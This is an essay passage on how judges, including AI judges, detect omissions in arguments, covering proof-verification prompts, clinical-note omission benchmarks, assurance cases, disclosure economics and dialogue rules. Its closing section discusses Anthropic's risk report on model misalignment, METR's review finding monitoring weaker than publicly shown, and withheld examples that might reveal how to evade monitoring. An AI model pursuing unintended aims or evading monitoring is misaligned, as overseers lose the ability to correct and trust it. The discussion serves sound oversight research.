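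Huang and Yang say that their judge seldom missed critical errors but sometimes reported gaps that no mathematician would worry about, though they did not measure either rate. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, compared the prompt with two others on 204 competition proofs. They used Qwen3-30B-A3 as the judge, allowed it up to 100,000 tokens per answer, and took the majority verdict from five attempts.

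| Prompt | Share of accepted proofs that were correct | Share of correct proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 18.3% | 99.9% |
| From the Open Proof Corpus | 22.9% | Nearly 100% |
| Huang and Yang's | 57.6% | 87.1% |

For every 100 correct proofs in the set, the model accepted about 447 flawed ones with the general-purpose prompt and about 64 with Huang and Yang's. The stricter prompt eliminated about 86% of the wrong acceptances, but with it the model rejected 13% of the correct proofs. Since the model was the same, much of its leniency with the general-purpose prompt can't have come from an inability to find fault. But the prompts differ in many ways, so the two categories may explain only part of the improvement.

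Results were less favourable in a second test, where Mahdavi and colleagues used solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of the solutions had the right answer. Under the general-purpose prompt, the judge accepted 74.9% of the solutions with right answers, and 58.2% of the solutions it accepted had right answers. Under Huang and Yang's prompt, these figures were 15.5% and 64.9%. Some of the rejections may have been justified, because a right answer can have poor support. Even so, the stricter prompt made the judge reject far more solutions without making it much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

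Training had a similar effect. After Mahdavi and colleagues trained the judge on human-graded proofs, using the Open Proof Corpus prompt, 54.0% of the competition proofs it accepted were correct, up from 22.9%. For the numerical problems, the figure rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%. The researchers suspect that the judge mostly learned to recognise proofs that look poorly justified, and improved only slightly at checking the mathematics.

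More capable judges make fewer of these mistakes but still make some. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, passed 7 of 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, although all 48 had critical errors. Adding a reference solution to the prompt or taking the majority of five verdicts did not fix this.

### Which cause explains a missed gap?

The evidence is strongest for a failure to search. Fu and colleagues' models and Chen and colleagues' reviewers were asked to find omissions, so they had no reason to forgive them. The models in the listing task could see every candidate but still left some out until they used reasoning to check each one. For answer keys without a fixed list of candidates, checking alone was not enough, because the reviewers had to think of the missing words themselves.

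The prompt comparison suggests that judges also notice some gaps without counting them as faults, because Qwen3-30B-A3 rejected far more flawed proofs when Huang and Yang's prompt instructed it to count gaps. But that prompt also requires a written check of every step, which may have made the judge read the proofs more carefully. Park and colleagues found that definitions of each flaw helped an AI judge catch omissions, but this result is similarly ambiguous because the definitions covered both what to look for and what to count as a fault.

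There is less evidence that judges fill in gaps without realizing it. The judge in LogicGraph may have accepted the step for this reason, but it may also have noticed the missing citation and accepted the step anyway.

A more direct test would have the judge write down, before giving a verdict, which premises the presenter cited for each step and what else the step needs. In the LogicGraph example, a judge that listed Rule 5 among the cited premises would have filled it in without noticing it was missing. A judge that listed it as missing but still passed the step would have noticed the gap and accepted it. A judge that never mentioned needing such a rule probably didn't check for missing premises. However, the written answers might not reflect how the judge normally reaches a verdict, and asking for them could make the judge more careful.

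## Does listing what must be covered help a judge find what is missing?

"Is anything missing?" is a hard question because an omission leaves nothing in the text to examine. A judge can replace it with narrower questions:

1. Before reading the argument, list what it must cover. The list comes from the conclusion or, if the argument summarises a document, from that document.
2. For each item on the list, check whether the argument includes it.
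3. Name each absent item.

The release manager would list the devices in the company's support policy (phones, tablets and laptops), then look for test results for each and find none for laptops. "There are no laptop tests" is also a witness, because the engineers can confirm it by rereading their report.

The manager should write the list first, because an incomplete list can make readers overlook whatever it leaves out. This happened to the mechanics who saw the shortened fault tree.

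Even a complete list leaves some faults undetected. If the engineers did test laptops, but only checked that they start up, the manager will still tick off all three devices. Checking that each item is present finds gaps in coverage, but it finds an unjustified leap only if the list also specifies what kind of evidence each item needs.

### A test on clinical notes

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether AI judges notice when such a note leaves something out. The researchers build evaluation tools commercially, and they designed one of the two methods they recommend. They have released the test notes, prompts and judgments, so others can check the results.

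The researchers began with transcripts of mock and scripted consultations. A model listed the facts that each transcript established, without seeing any note, and the list went through three further checks. The researchers then repaired a note until it matched the list, and made a flawed copy that differed in one respect. In 298 of the 500 pairs, the flawed copy lacked the main statement of a fact, and in the other 202 it had something added or altered. The main results come from 495 pairs.

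The eight judge designs combined three choices. The judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether anything important was missing. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered once, or eight times with the answers averaged. All eight designs used the same model, which did not reason before answering.

Fox and colleagues first measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below its clean version, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight designs achieved 0.79 to 0.94 on additions and alterations but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. AbsenceBench found a similar difference between inserted and deleted lines.

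A judge in a hospital has no clean version of the same note to compare with, so the flag rate on single notes matters more. The best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of clean notes, which is little better than flagging at random. The yes-or-no designs that asked about completeness flagged 40–42% of notes with omissions, but also about 32% of clean notes.

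### Remedies that failed

Three of the five remedies were the design choices of asking about completeness, using a score and asking eight times. Each raised the paired score on omissions by 0.04 to 0.05 on average, but none produced a usable detector. Fox and colleagues call a detector usable if it flags flawed notes more often than clean ones, by more than chance would explain, and flags at most 10% of clean ones.

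The fourth remedy was to reword the prompt of a judge that the researchers' company runs in production. The prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors", and deleting it didn't help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% without increasing false alarms, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of clean notes.

Finally, a program called GEPA rewrote the prompts. It runs a prompt on examples, reads descriptions of the mistakes and tries a new version. Its most promising rewrite scored 5.2 percentage points above the original prompt on the notes used to select it, but 2.3 points below it on new notes.

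### Two methods that worked

Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that follows the three steps at the start of this section. One model call lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second call removes weak or duplicate facts and grades how important each remaining one is. The judge then decides separately whether the note contains each of the remaining facts, of which there are about 38. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

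Averaging the verdicts would hide most omissions. One missing fact out of 38 changes the average by

1 / 38 ≈ 2.6 percentage points

and clean notes already vary by more than that. On a set of notes kept apart from the prompt searches, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of omissions with 2.1% false alarms. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same false alarms, using the same verdicts.

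The other method used a prompt from GEPA's search that told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. It performed badly at first, flagging 23.0% of notes with omissions and 21.9% of clean ones, because the model had no room to carry out the instructions. When the researchers let the model reason first, it gave most clean notes 10 out of 10, so they could treat any lower score as a flag. They took the majority verdict from three runs.

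Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 notes, of which 300 have an omission. The benchmark rates would give:

| | Pipeline | GEPA prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Flawed notes found (of 300) | 74 | 111 |
| Clean notes flagged (of 700) | 19 | 43 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 72% |

The GEPA prompt and the pipeline both miss most of the flawed notes. The GEPA prompt finds 37 more of them than the pipeline and raises 24 more false alarms. It costs about a tenth as much, at $0.046 a note compared with $0.45. But it gives only a score, so a clinician has to reread the whole note, whereas the pipeline identifies the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin.

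These results depend heavily on the share of notes that are flawed. In a companion audit of 565 notes from three commercial scribes, reviewers verified an omission in 87, or about 15%. With 150 flawed notes in 1,000, the pipeline would find 37 of them and raise 23 false alarms, while the GEPA prompt would find 55 and raise 53.

### Is it the list or the separate verdicts?

Fox and colleagues also gave the pipeline's list to an ordinary judge, which still had to give one overall score. These are the paired scores on 131 omissions:

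| Judge | Paired score |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.570 |
| One overall score, with the list | 0.634 |
| One overall score, with reasoning | 0.670 |
| One overall score, with the list and reasoning | 0.699 |
| Separate verdict on each listed fact, without reasoning | 0.786 |

The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786. This estimate is rough, because the result with the list comes from one run and the last row uses a simpler version of the pipeline with a slightly different list. But it suggests that a judge should have to answer every item on a checklist, because providing the list is not enough.

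The list must also leave out minor details, because good notes omit them. A crude version with about 62 unaudited facts flagged 98.7% of clean notes. Extending the pipeline's rule from critical facts to include those graded "supporting" raised detection to 59.0% and false alarms to 35.7%. At the hospital with 300 flawed notes, the extended rule would find 177 of them and wrongly flag 250 clean ones.

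### How far to trust the result

The pipeline and the procedure that built the benchmark both begin by listing the transcript's facts, so the pipeline might be good at finding only the kind of gap that the procedure creates. Fox and colleagues reply that the crude version, which used different prompts, ranked the pairs about as well. They also had a physician review ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which judgment came from which. The physician sided with the pipeline all ten times. This is useful evidence, but the physician was one of the authors, and no outside clinician has reviewed the judges' outputs.

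Some independent evidence suggests that AI judges have trouble finding what is missing. Fox and colleagues cite a study by DeLucia and colleagues, which found that AI judges did little better than chance at assessing the completeness of medical chatbot answers. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed errors and omissions about equally often, so having more trouble with omissions than with errors may be peculiar to AI judges.

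The rates changed sharply on 261 notes written by the commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of the others, while the GEPA prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Real notes leave out more facts than the repaired ones, and some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the audit missed. With a new threshold, the GEPA prompt flagged 32.2% of notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of the others. Anyone who adopts either method should first measure false alarms on their own notes.

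The pipeline is also poor at detecting additions. Its average coverage gave a paired score of 0.661 on added and altered content, lower than all eight original designs, while the GEPA prompt scored 0.978 on the same pairs. An invented symptom doesn't remove anything from the list, so a hospital would need another judge to look for inventions.

### A fact that survives in the wrong place

Both methods failed when a note stated a fact twice and the researchers removed only the main statement. For example, they might remove a finding from the examination section but leave a mention of it in the doctor's conclusions. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the GEPA prompt flagged four (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate.

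In 55 of 61 of these pairs, the surviving statement was under a different heading. A judge that looks for the fact anywhere in the note is right to say it is there, but whether the note is flawed depends on how people use it. A doctor who checks only the examination section will miss a fact stated elsewhere, though one who reads the whole note will probably find it.

Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, though they have not tested this. The judge would check whether the examination section records a finding, not just whether the note mentions it. Lists for other kinds of argument may need to be as specific. For example, if a list requires a laptop test, the word "laptops" in an update report's introduction shouldn't satisfy it.

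### How engineers justify a split

Engineers face the same problem when they write an assurance case. They divide a large claim into smaller ones until they can support each one directly with evidence. They may divide a claim about a system by component, hazard, operating mode or stage of its life. In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) analysed how real cases are structured and derived a set of standard steps, or blocks.

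Dividing a claim in this way is called *decomposition*. As Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, the subclaims and a separate side claim should together guarantee the claim above them:

side claim ∧ subclaim 1 ∧ … ∧ subclaim n ⇒ main claim

where ∧ means "and". For the software update, the side claim would be that phones and tablets are the only supported devices.

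A complete list of parts isn't always enough, because the whole can fail even if every part passes. Suppose a system must respond within 10 milliseconds, and engineers show that its three components take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, for a total of 9. If passing data between them takes another 2 milliseconds, the system can take 11. A judge who checked only that the engineers had tested every component would miss this.

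Some notations require engineers to write down why a set of subclaims is enough to support a claim, because this reason is otherwise easy to assume. But the Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way of drawing assurance cases, lets engineers link a claim directly to its subclaims without writing a justification. Two reviewers may then approve the same diagram while assuming different reasons why the subclaims are enough.

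*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives a small example. An electrician installs a light and argues that it is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. The side claim is that nothing else needs checking. A reviewer objects that checking these three parts is not enough, because any of them might work today but fail soon.

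The electrician can answer part of this objection by showing that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, but nobody has investigated whether the switch and wiring will last, so the objection remains open. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' rules, the side claim and the claim that the light is OK both become "unsupported", but not false. The electrician can repair the case by defining "OK" as working now and for some stated period, then supporting each part separately.

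The electrician's list covered every part of the light but only one period of time. A judge might have found this gap by first asking what "OK" had to mean, but would not have found it by searching for a fourth component.

Someone still has to look for such objections. Bloomfield and colleagues compare this search to the search for hazards in the system itself and treat it as a separate problem.

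### Fallacies in real safety arguments

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for faulty reasoning in three published safety cases. One argued for letting aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe, another concerned a proposed radioactive waste store in Swiss clay, and the third covered air traffic management across all European airspace. Two of the researchers reviewed each argument separately, then agreed on which of their comments identified real fallacies.

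| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The reviewers overlapped very little. In the vertical separation case, they found 15 and 18 fallacies but had only

15 + 18 − 29 = 4

in common. Part of the difference arose because reviewer A stopped marking a fallacy that kept recurring. That doesn't explain the results for omitted evidence. The agreed totals include five cases of it across the three arguments, and only one reviewer noticed each of them. There may well have been others that neither noticed, although five is too few to estimate how many.

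Both reviewers did notice two cases of *fallacious composition*, the error of concluding that a system is safe because its parts are safe, without considering how the parts interact. One version of the airspace argument divided Europe into regions and gave reasons why each was safe, but left out what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next. As with the 10-millisecond system, a complete list of regions would not have exposed this omission.

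The vertical separation case also shows why a presence check can pass an argument too easily. The case had four premises for the claim that there was enough direct evidence of the validity of flight crew training. In three of them, the only claim was that the airlines' training requirements or other aspects of the programme had been specified. Greenwell and colleagues judged that only one premise was relevant to whether the design was valid. A judge with "evidence about training" on a checklist could have counted all four premises as meeting that item.

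A 2006 paper lists 33 types of fallacy for reviewers to look for. Such a list may remind a reviewer to ask about interactions, but it doesn't identify which interactions matter in a particular system. The paper describes plans for controlled trials to test whether the list improves detection, so it gives no detection rates for reviewers who used it.

### AI models as reviewers of safety cases

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, asked four language models to review human-written safety and other assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. Each model judged the cases on four criteria from the Goal Structuring Notation standard. The last and most demanding criterion was whether the premises together are enough to support the conclusion, including whether they cover all of it.

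The models rated each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed), described any problems and suggested repairs. Yu and colleagues tried plain instructions, instructions broken into steps, and instructions with an example of a human review. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1. But the models sometimes invented problems or gave advice too general to be useful, and the researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

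They scored the reviews on coherence, usefulness and informativeness. A review could do well on all three and still miss an important gap, so these scores can't replace detection and false-alarm rates. All four models are also much weaker than the best models available now.

Some of the general advice may be due to the prompts, which specified the kinds of fault to look for but did not list what a particular system's argument had to cover. Fox and colleagues tested a judge of roughly this sort, which split its assessment of a clinical note into several broad criteria. Its paired score was 0.568 on omissions and 0.890 on additions and alterations, much like the ordinary judges' scores. General advice such as "consider further hazards" fits any safety case, whereas "the case does not cover hand-overs between regions" gives the engineers something to check.

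### Who writes the list?

When an argument reports on a fixed source, a judge can extract the list of what must be covered from that source. Fox and colleagues tested this on 30 consultations they had scripted themselves, with a list of facts for each. A model extracted lists using only the transcripts, and 27 of its lists passed an audit. In those 27 consultations, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts.

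Extracting lists from recorded conversations was harder. With the first version of the extraction prompt, the lists for 19 of 57 consultations between clinicians and actors had serious errors. Some came from speech-recognition mistakes that the model listed as definite facts. After several revisions to the prompt, the number of consultations with serious errors fell to four.

Someone also has to decide which facts matter. When two AI models graded the importance of the same details, they agreed barely more than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). In a later comparison with two different models and a written rubric, kappa was 0.66. As with mathematical proofs, a written standard seems to help, although the change of models could explain part of the difference.

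An open question, such as how a software update might harm its users, has no source from which a judge can extract a complete list of what must be covered. The judge has to think of the items, and earlier sections showed that people and AI models often fail to do so. If the judge and the presenter forget the same item, checking the argument against the list won't reveal that it is missing.

A list can include most of what an argument should cover and still expose few of its gaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge's list includes 80% of what an argument should cover. If the judge's oversights are unrelated to the presenter's, the list will expose about 80 of every 100 gaps. But presenters tend to forget things that are hard to think of, and the judge's list may include only 30% of those, in which case it would expose only about 30 of every 100 gaps. The judge's and presenter's oversights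 could overlap even more if one AI model writes both the argument and the list.

Engineers often take their list of what an argument must cover from a safety standard, so the list at least comes from someone other than the presenter. But a standard can have gaps too, and many standards prescribe how to develop a system rather than what would show that it is safe. Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez warn in *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations* that arguing that engineers followed the prescribed process can't ensure that the evidence is sufficient.

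A judge can make shared oversights less likely by dividing the claim in more than one way. For the light, one list could cover the bulb, the switch and the wiring, and another could cover today and the coming years. The release manager could compare the support policy with records of which devices download updates. This is sensible, but the studies above do not measure how many more gaps it finds.

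Presenters can also explain how they looked for missing items. Greenwell and colleagues give the example of concluding in a safety case that engineers have identified all credible hazards because there is no evidence of others. This is a fallacy if nobody searched for others, but a thorough search that found none would support the conclusion.

The radioactive waste case did describe the search for scenarios. A panel of experts chose which uncertain scenarios to analyse, so the list depended on their judgment. Greenwell and colleagues recommended that the argument also include some of the scenarios the panel had rejected, with the reasons for rejecting them. A judge could then dispute a rejection without having to think of the scenario first, but still wouldn't see scenarios that none of the experts had suggested.

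## When should silence count against the presenter?

A judge who notices that something is missing must still decide what its absence means. If the engineers don't mention laptop tests, they may have run none, seen failures, or run successful tests and forgotten to include them. Judges can easily misread silence. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing response to an internal survey question as a negative response.

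Economists have studied when a judge should count silence against the presenter, and philosophers have designed rules of discussion under which the presenter can't stay silent.

### Why silence can mean the worst

Two papers from 1981, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, consider a seller who could prove how good a product is but doesn't have to. Both conclude that buyers should be very suspicious if the seller keeps quiet.

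Suppose a presenter's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The presenter knows the number and can either prove it or stay silent. The judge estimates the number as accurately as possible, and the presenter wants a high estimate.

At first, the judge might read silence as the average, 3. A presenter with a 4 or a 5 then does better by proving it. But the judge can work this out, and so must lower the estimate for anyone who stays silent:

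| Who might be silent | Average quality | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

The judge now reads silence as a 1. Economists call this process *unravelling*. It can happen at once, because a judge who follows the reasoning to the end reads silence as a 1 from the start, and every presenter with a 2 or more then discloses.

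The same reasoning applies to statements that are true but vague. If a presenter proves only that the number is at least 3, the judge should assume it is exactly 3, since a presenter with a 4 would have proved that instead. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts call this a sceptical strategy, in which the judge assumes the worst that is consistent with what the presenter has shown. A release manager who followed it would assume the update fails on laptops until the engineers showed otherwise.

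Courts have long done something similar. In the English case of *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce the jewel at trial, so the judge told the jury to value it as one of the finest quality unless he produced it.

### When the worst reading is too harsh

Unravelling requires a presenter who knows the number, can prove it without effort or expense, and cannot fake the proof. The judge must know all this, know which way the presenter wants to push the estimate, and be sceptical enough. Few real arguments meet all these conditions.

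One common problem is that the presenter may have no evidence, which Dye analysed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose that 50 of 100 presenters have no proof of their quality, and can't prove that they have none. These 50 must stay silent, and their average quality is 3. The other 50 include ten at each level. If those with a 1 or a 2 hide it, the average quality of the silent presenters is

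(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 70 ≈ 2.57

A presenter with a 3 still gains by disclosing, but one with a 1 or a 2 does better by staying silent among those with nothing to show, so the unravelling stops. Only 20 of the 70 silent presenters are concealing anything, so a judge who rated all 70 at 1 would be unfair to most of them.

If only 10 of the 100 lack evidence, silence becomes more damning. There are now 18 presenters with evidence at each level, and only those with a 1 stay silent. The average is

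(10 × 3 + 18 × 1) / 28 ≈ 1.71

Before holding silence against a presenter, a judge should consider how likely the presenter is to have the missing evidence. Engineers at a company that routinely tests every device have less excuse for omitting laptop results than a volunteer who owns only a phone.

Disclosure can also hurt the presenter, for instance by revealing a trade secret, a case Verrecchia studied in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose the presenter loses 0.75 points by providing proof. When the judge reads silence as 2, a presenter with a 3 still discloses, because 3 − 0.75 = 2.25. But when the judge reads silence as 1.5, a presenter with a 2 stays silent, because disclosing would leave only 1.25, and the reasoning stops with silence worth 1.5.

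The most serious difficulty for a judge of arguments is not knowing what evidence could exist. In the example, everybody knows there is a number, but a manager who has forgotten about laptops doesn't know there is a silence to interpret. Claims about AI risk often leave readers in this position. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control. Without a standard set of results to expect, a reader will find it hard to notice that one is missing.

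American courts have a rule that reflects some of these conditions. In *Graves v. United States* (1893), the Supreme Court said that a jury may presume a missing witness would have hurt a party's case only if that party had a special power to produce the witness and the testimony could have shed light on what happened. If either side could have called the witness, or the witness knew nothing useful, the jury can infer very little from the absence.

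### Most people are not sceptical enough

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unravelling in a laboratory game much like the example. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or revealed nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. Participants played 45 rounds.

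Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, so the unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who revealed nothing. The senders who withheld low numbers therefore seem to have understood the game quite well and to have correctly expected to benefit.

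Suppose, with invented numbers, that receivers read silence as 2.5. Senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent and the rest disclose. The silent senders average 1.5, so receivers overestimate them by one point. If receivers become more suspicious and read silence as 1.8, senders with a 2 will disclose and only those with a 1 will stay silent. Receivers still overestimate the silent senders by 0.8, but they now learn the truth in four cases out of five instead of three.

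Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. A judge who learns the truth after every decision can notice that what presenters leave out is usually bad. People who oversee work they can't fully check rarely get that feedback.

Consumers make similar mistakes in real markets. Film studios sometimes withhold films from critics before release, and those films tend to be poor. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) compared about 1,300 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10–30% higher US box office revenue, after controlling for quality. Studios chose which films to withhold, so other differences between the films could explain part of this. But audiences were more disappointed by the withheld films than expected, which suggests many people had not taken the missing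 reviews as a warning.

*The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) found incomplete unravelling in the market for salad dressing. Before American law required nutrition labels, makers of low-fat dressings labelled them voluntarily, while the unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content. When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost market share. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled dressings, the new labels should not have reduced that share.

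Judges can respond by being more suspicious or by requiring disclosure. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence means. This advice resembles the on-screen reminder that reduced neglect in Enke's experiment.

### What a competing presenter adds

Milgrom and Roberts also showed that competition between presenters can protect a judge who isn't sceptical. Suppose a rival knows the presenter's number, can prove it too, and wants the judge's estimate to be low. The judge takes silence to mean 3, without considering anyone's motives. The presenter proves the number if it is 4 or 5, and the rival proves it if it is 1 or 2. If neither speaks, the number is 3, so the judge is right every time.

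The judge's starting guess hardly matters, because either the presenter or the rival gains by correcting it whenever it is wrong. If the judge takes silence to mean 2.5, the presenter will prove the true value when it is 3, 4 or 5, and the rival will prove it when it is 1 or 2.

Relying on a rival to expose omissions works only if the rival has the evidence and wants the opposite result. Two engineers who both hope to release the update on Friday have little reason to point out what the other left out, and a rival who hasn't thought of laptops can't mention them.

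### Asking a question puts the silence on the record

A judge can also ask the presenter directly. If the manager asks "Did you test laptops?", the engineers can show their results, admit that they have none, evade the question or lie. Anyone reading the exchange can see which they did. If they falsely answer yes, they are no longer just leaving something out but making a false statement, which the manager can check against the test logs. Greenblatt typically got an honest admission when asking an AI model about unfinished work.

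Asking a question can also separate presenters who have no evidence from those who are hiding it. In the example based on Dye's analysis, 70 of 100 presenters were silent. Suppose the judge asks each of them whether they have evidence, and can detect and punish a false answer. The 50 who have none will say so, and the judge can rate them at 3, their true average. The other 20 must disclose their evidence or refuse, and the judge can now assume the worst of any who refuse. If the judge could not check the answers, all 70 would say they had no evidence, and the judge would be no better off. When the presenter is an AI agent, activity logs may provide that check.

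Philosophers have built formal versions of this procedure. In *Fallacies* (1970), Charles Hamblin described *dialogue games*, in which fixed rules determine what each participant may say next. Each participant has a *commitment store*, a public list of the statements they currently stand by. If one participant challenges a statement in the other's store by asking "Why?", the other must support or withdraw it.

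In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Walton and Krabbe developed games for people trying to persuade each other. Participants must defend their assertions when challenged, but they don't have to defend concessions, which are claims they merely accept. This keeps the burden of proof on whoever is trying to establish a claim. For example, a manager who accepts for the moment that the phone tests were thorough doesn't have to prove it.

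Suppose the manager challenges the claim that the update is safe on all supported devices, and the engineers cite their tests on phones and tablets. The manager accepts the tests but asks why they show that the update is safe on every supported device. As a warrant, the engineers could say that phones and tablets are the only supported devices, but the manager can check this and find it false. If they offer no warrant, they must withdraw the original claim, perhaps replacing it with the narrower one that the update is safe on phones and tablets. Either way, the manager can find the gap without first thinking of laptops.

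The rules don't guarantee that the support is good, so somebody must still assess each answer. A judge can also only challenge what the presenter has said, so the engineers could answer every challenge to their tests without mentioning the customer's wiped tablet. To learn about it, the manager would have to ask a broader question, such as whether any customer has reported a fault.

### Questions for each type of argument

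A judge who doesn't know the subject may still recognise the type of argument. Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued common types, each with *critical questions* that its presenter should be able to answer. When somebody argues that a claim is true because an expert said so, the judge can ask:

- How credible is this person as an expert?
- Is the claim within their field?
- What exactly did they say?
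- Are they personally trustworthy?
- Do other experts agree?
- What evidence did they base their opinion on?

Many appeals to experts leave several questions about the expert unanswered, and treating every unanswered question as a fault would make almost any such argument fail. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) divides an argument's premises by who must support them. A judge may take some assumptions for granted until somebody questions them, and then the presenter must support them. For exceptions, the questioner must provide evidence first. For example, the presenter must answer if somebody asks what evidence the expert relied on, but anyone who suggests that the expert is dishonest must first give some reason to think so.

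By this standard, the manager could ask whether the tests covered every supported device and wouldn't have to give a reason for doubt, but would need evidence to accuse the engineers of forging their logs. If the engineers don't answer the question about coverage, that should count against them, but ignoring a baseless accusation should count for little.

Critical questions are easy to reuse because they come from the type of argument. But like Greenwell and colleagues' list of fallacies, they don't identify what a particular case must cover.

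### Endless demands for support

Questions are cheap to ask and often expensive to answer. If every answer consists of two new statements and the questioner challenges each of those, ten rounds of questions require

2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046

statements. A hostile questioner can exhaust an honest presenter this way, then point to the first unanswered question as evidence of a gap.

A judge must at some point accept a step without asking for another premise, because demanding a warrant for every step can go on forever, even in a very short argument. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles adds the premise that if the first two are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise accepts this too, but asks why the three premises establish the conclusion. Achilles has to add a fourth,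 and the Tortoise can then ask the same question about all four.

Dialogue theorists have proposed several ways to stop this. Hamblin's rules allow participants to challenge only statements they don't accept themselves. In *A Systematic Theory of Argumentation* (2004), van Eemeren and Grootendorst have the two sides agree on starting points before they argue, and forbid them from repeating a move. Van Laar and Krabbe (2013) argue in *The Burden of Criticism* that a critic must sometimes explain an objection, so that the presenter knows what would answer it.

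These limits can protect presenters too much. Suppose the manager and the engineers begin by agreeing that the company's test plan is adequate, but the plan omits laptops. Under the rule against challenging starting points, no one could then object to the omission. A judge could instead allow a fixed number of questions and let the questioner choose them, so that each pointless question uses up a chance to ask a good one. The proposals mostly describe how people ought to argue, so we can't tell from them how many gaps each limit would hide or how many false alarms it would prevent.

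### Withheld examples in a risk report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report has a long appendix on how the company monitors its own use of the models, with a section on important limitations. Anthropic removed some material from the public version.

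*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the argument using the internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

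A reader of the public version could tell that Anthropic had left out material it evidently possessed, so it couldn't have been silent for lack of evidence. Anthropic also admitted in the appendix that its monitoring had limitations. The reader could reasonably have trusted the monitoring somewhat less than its description suggested.

The reader could not tell how much less. A developer might withhold examples because they are embarrassing, or because they would show people how to evade the monitoring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all developers have weak monitoring and that 80% of those withhold examples. If 40% of developers with strong monitoring also withhold them for security, the probability that a developer who withholds examples has weak monitoring is

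0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67%

If 70% of developers with strong monitoring withhold examples, a developer's silence raises the probability that its monitoring is weak only from the reader's initial 50% to about 53%. A judge can learn less from silence when there are better innocent reasons for it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, noticed that his favourable verdict in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) depended on presuming that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst of what it knew.

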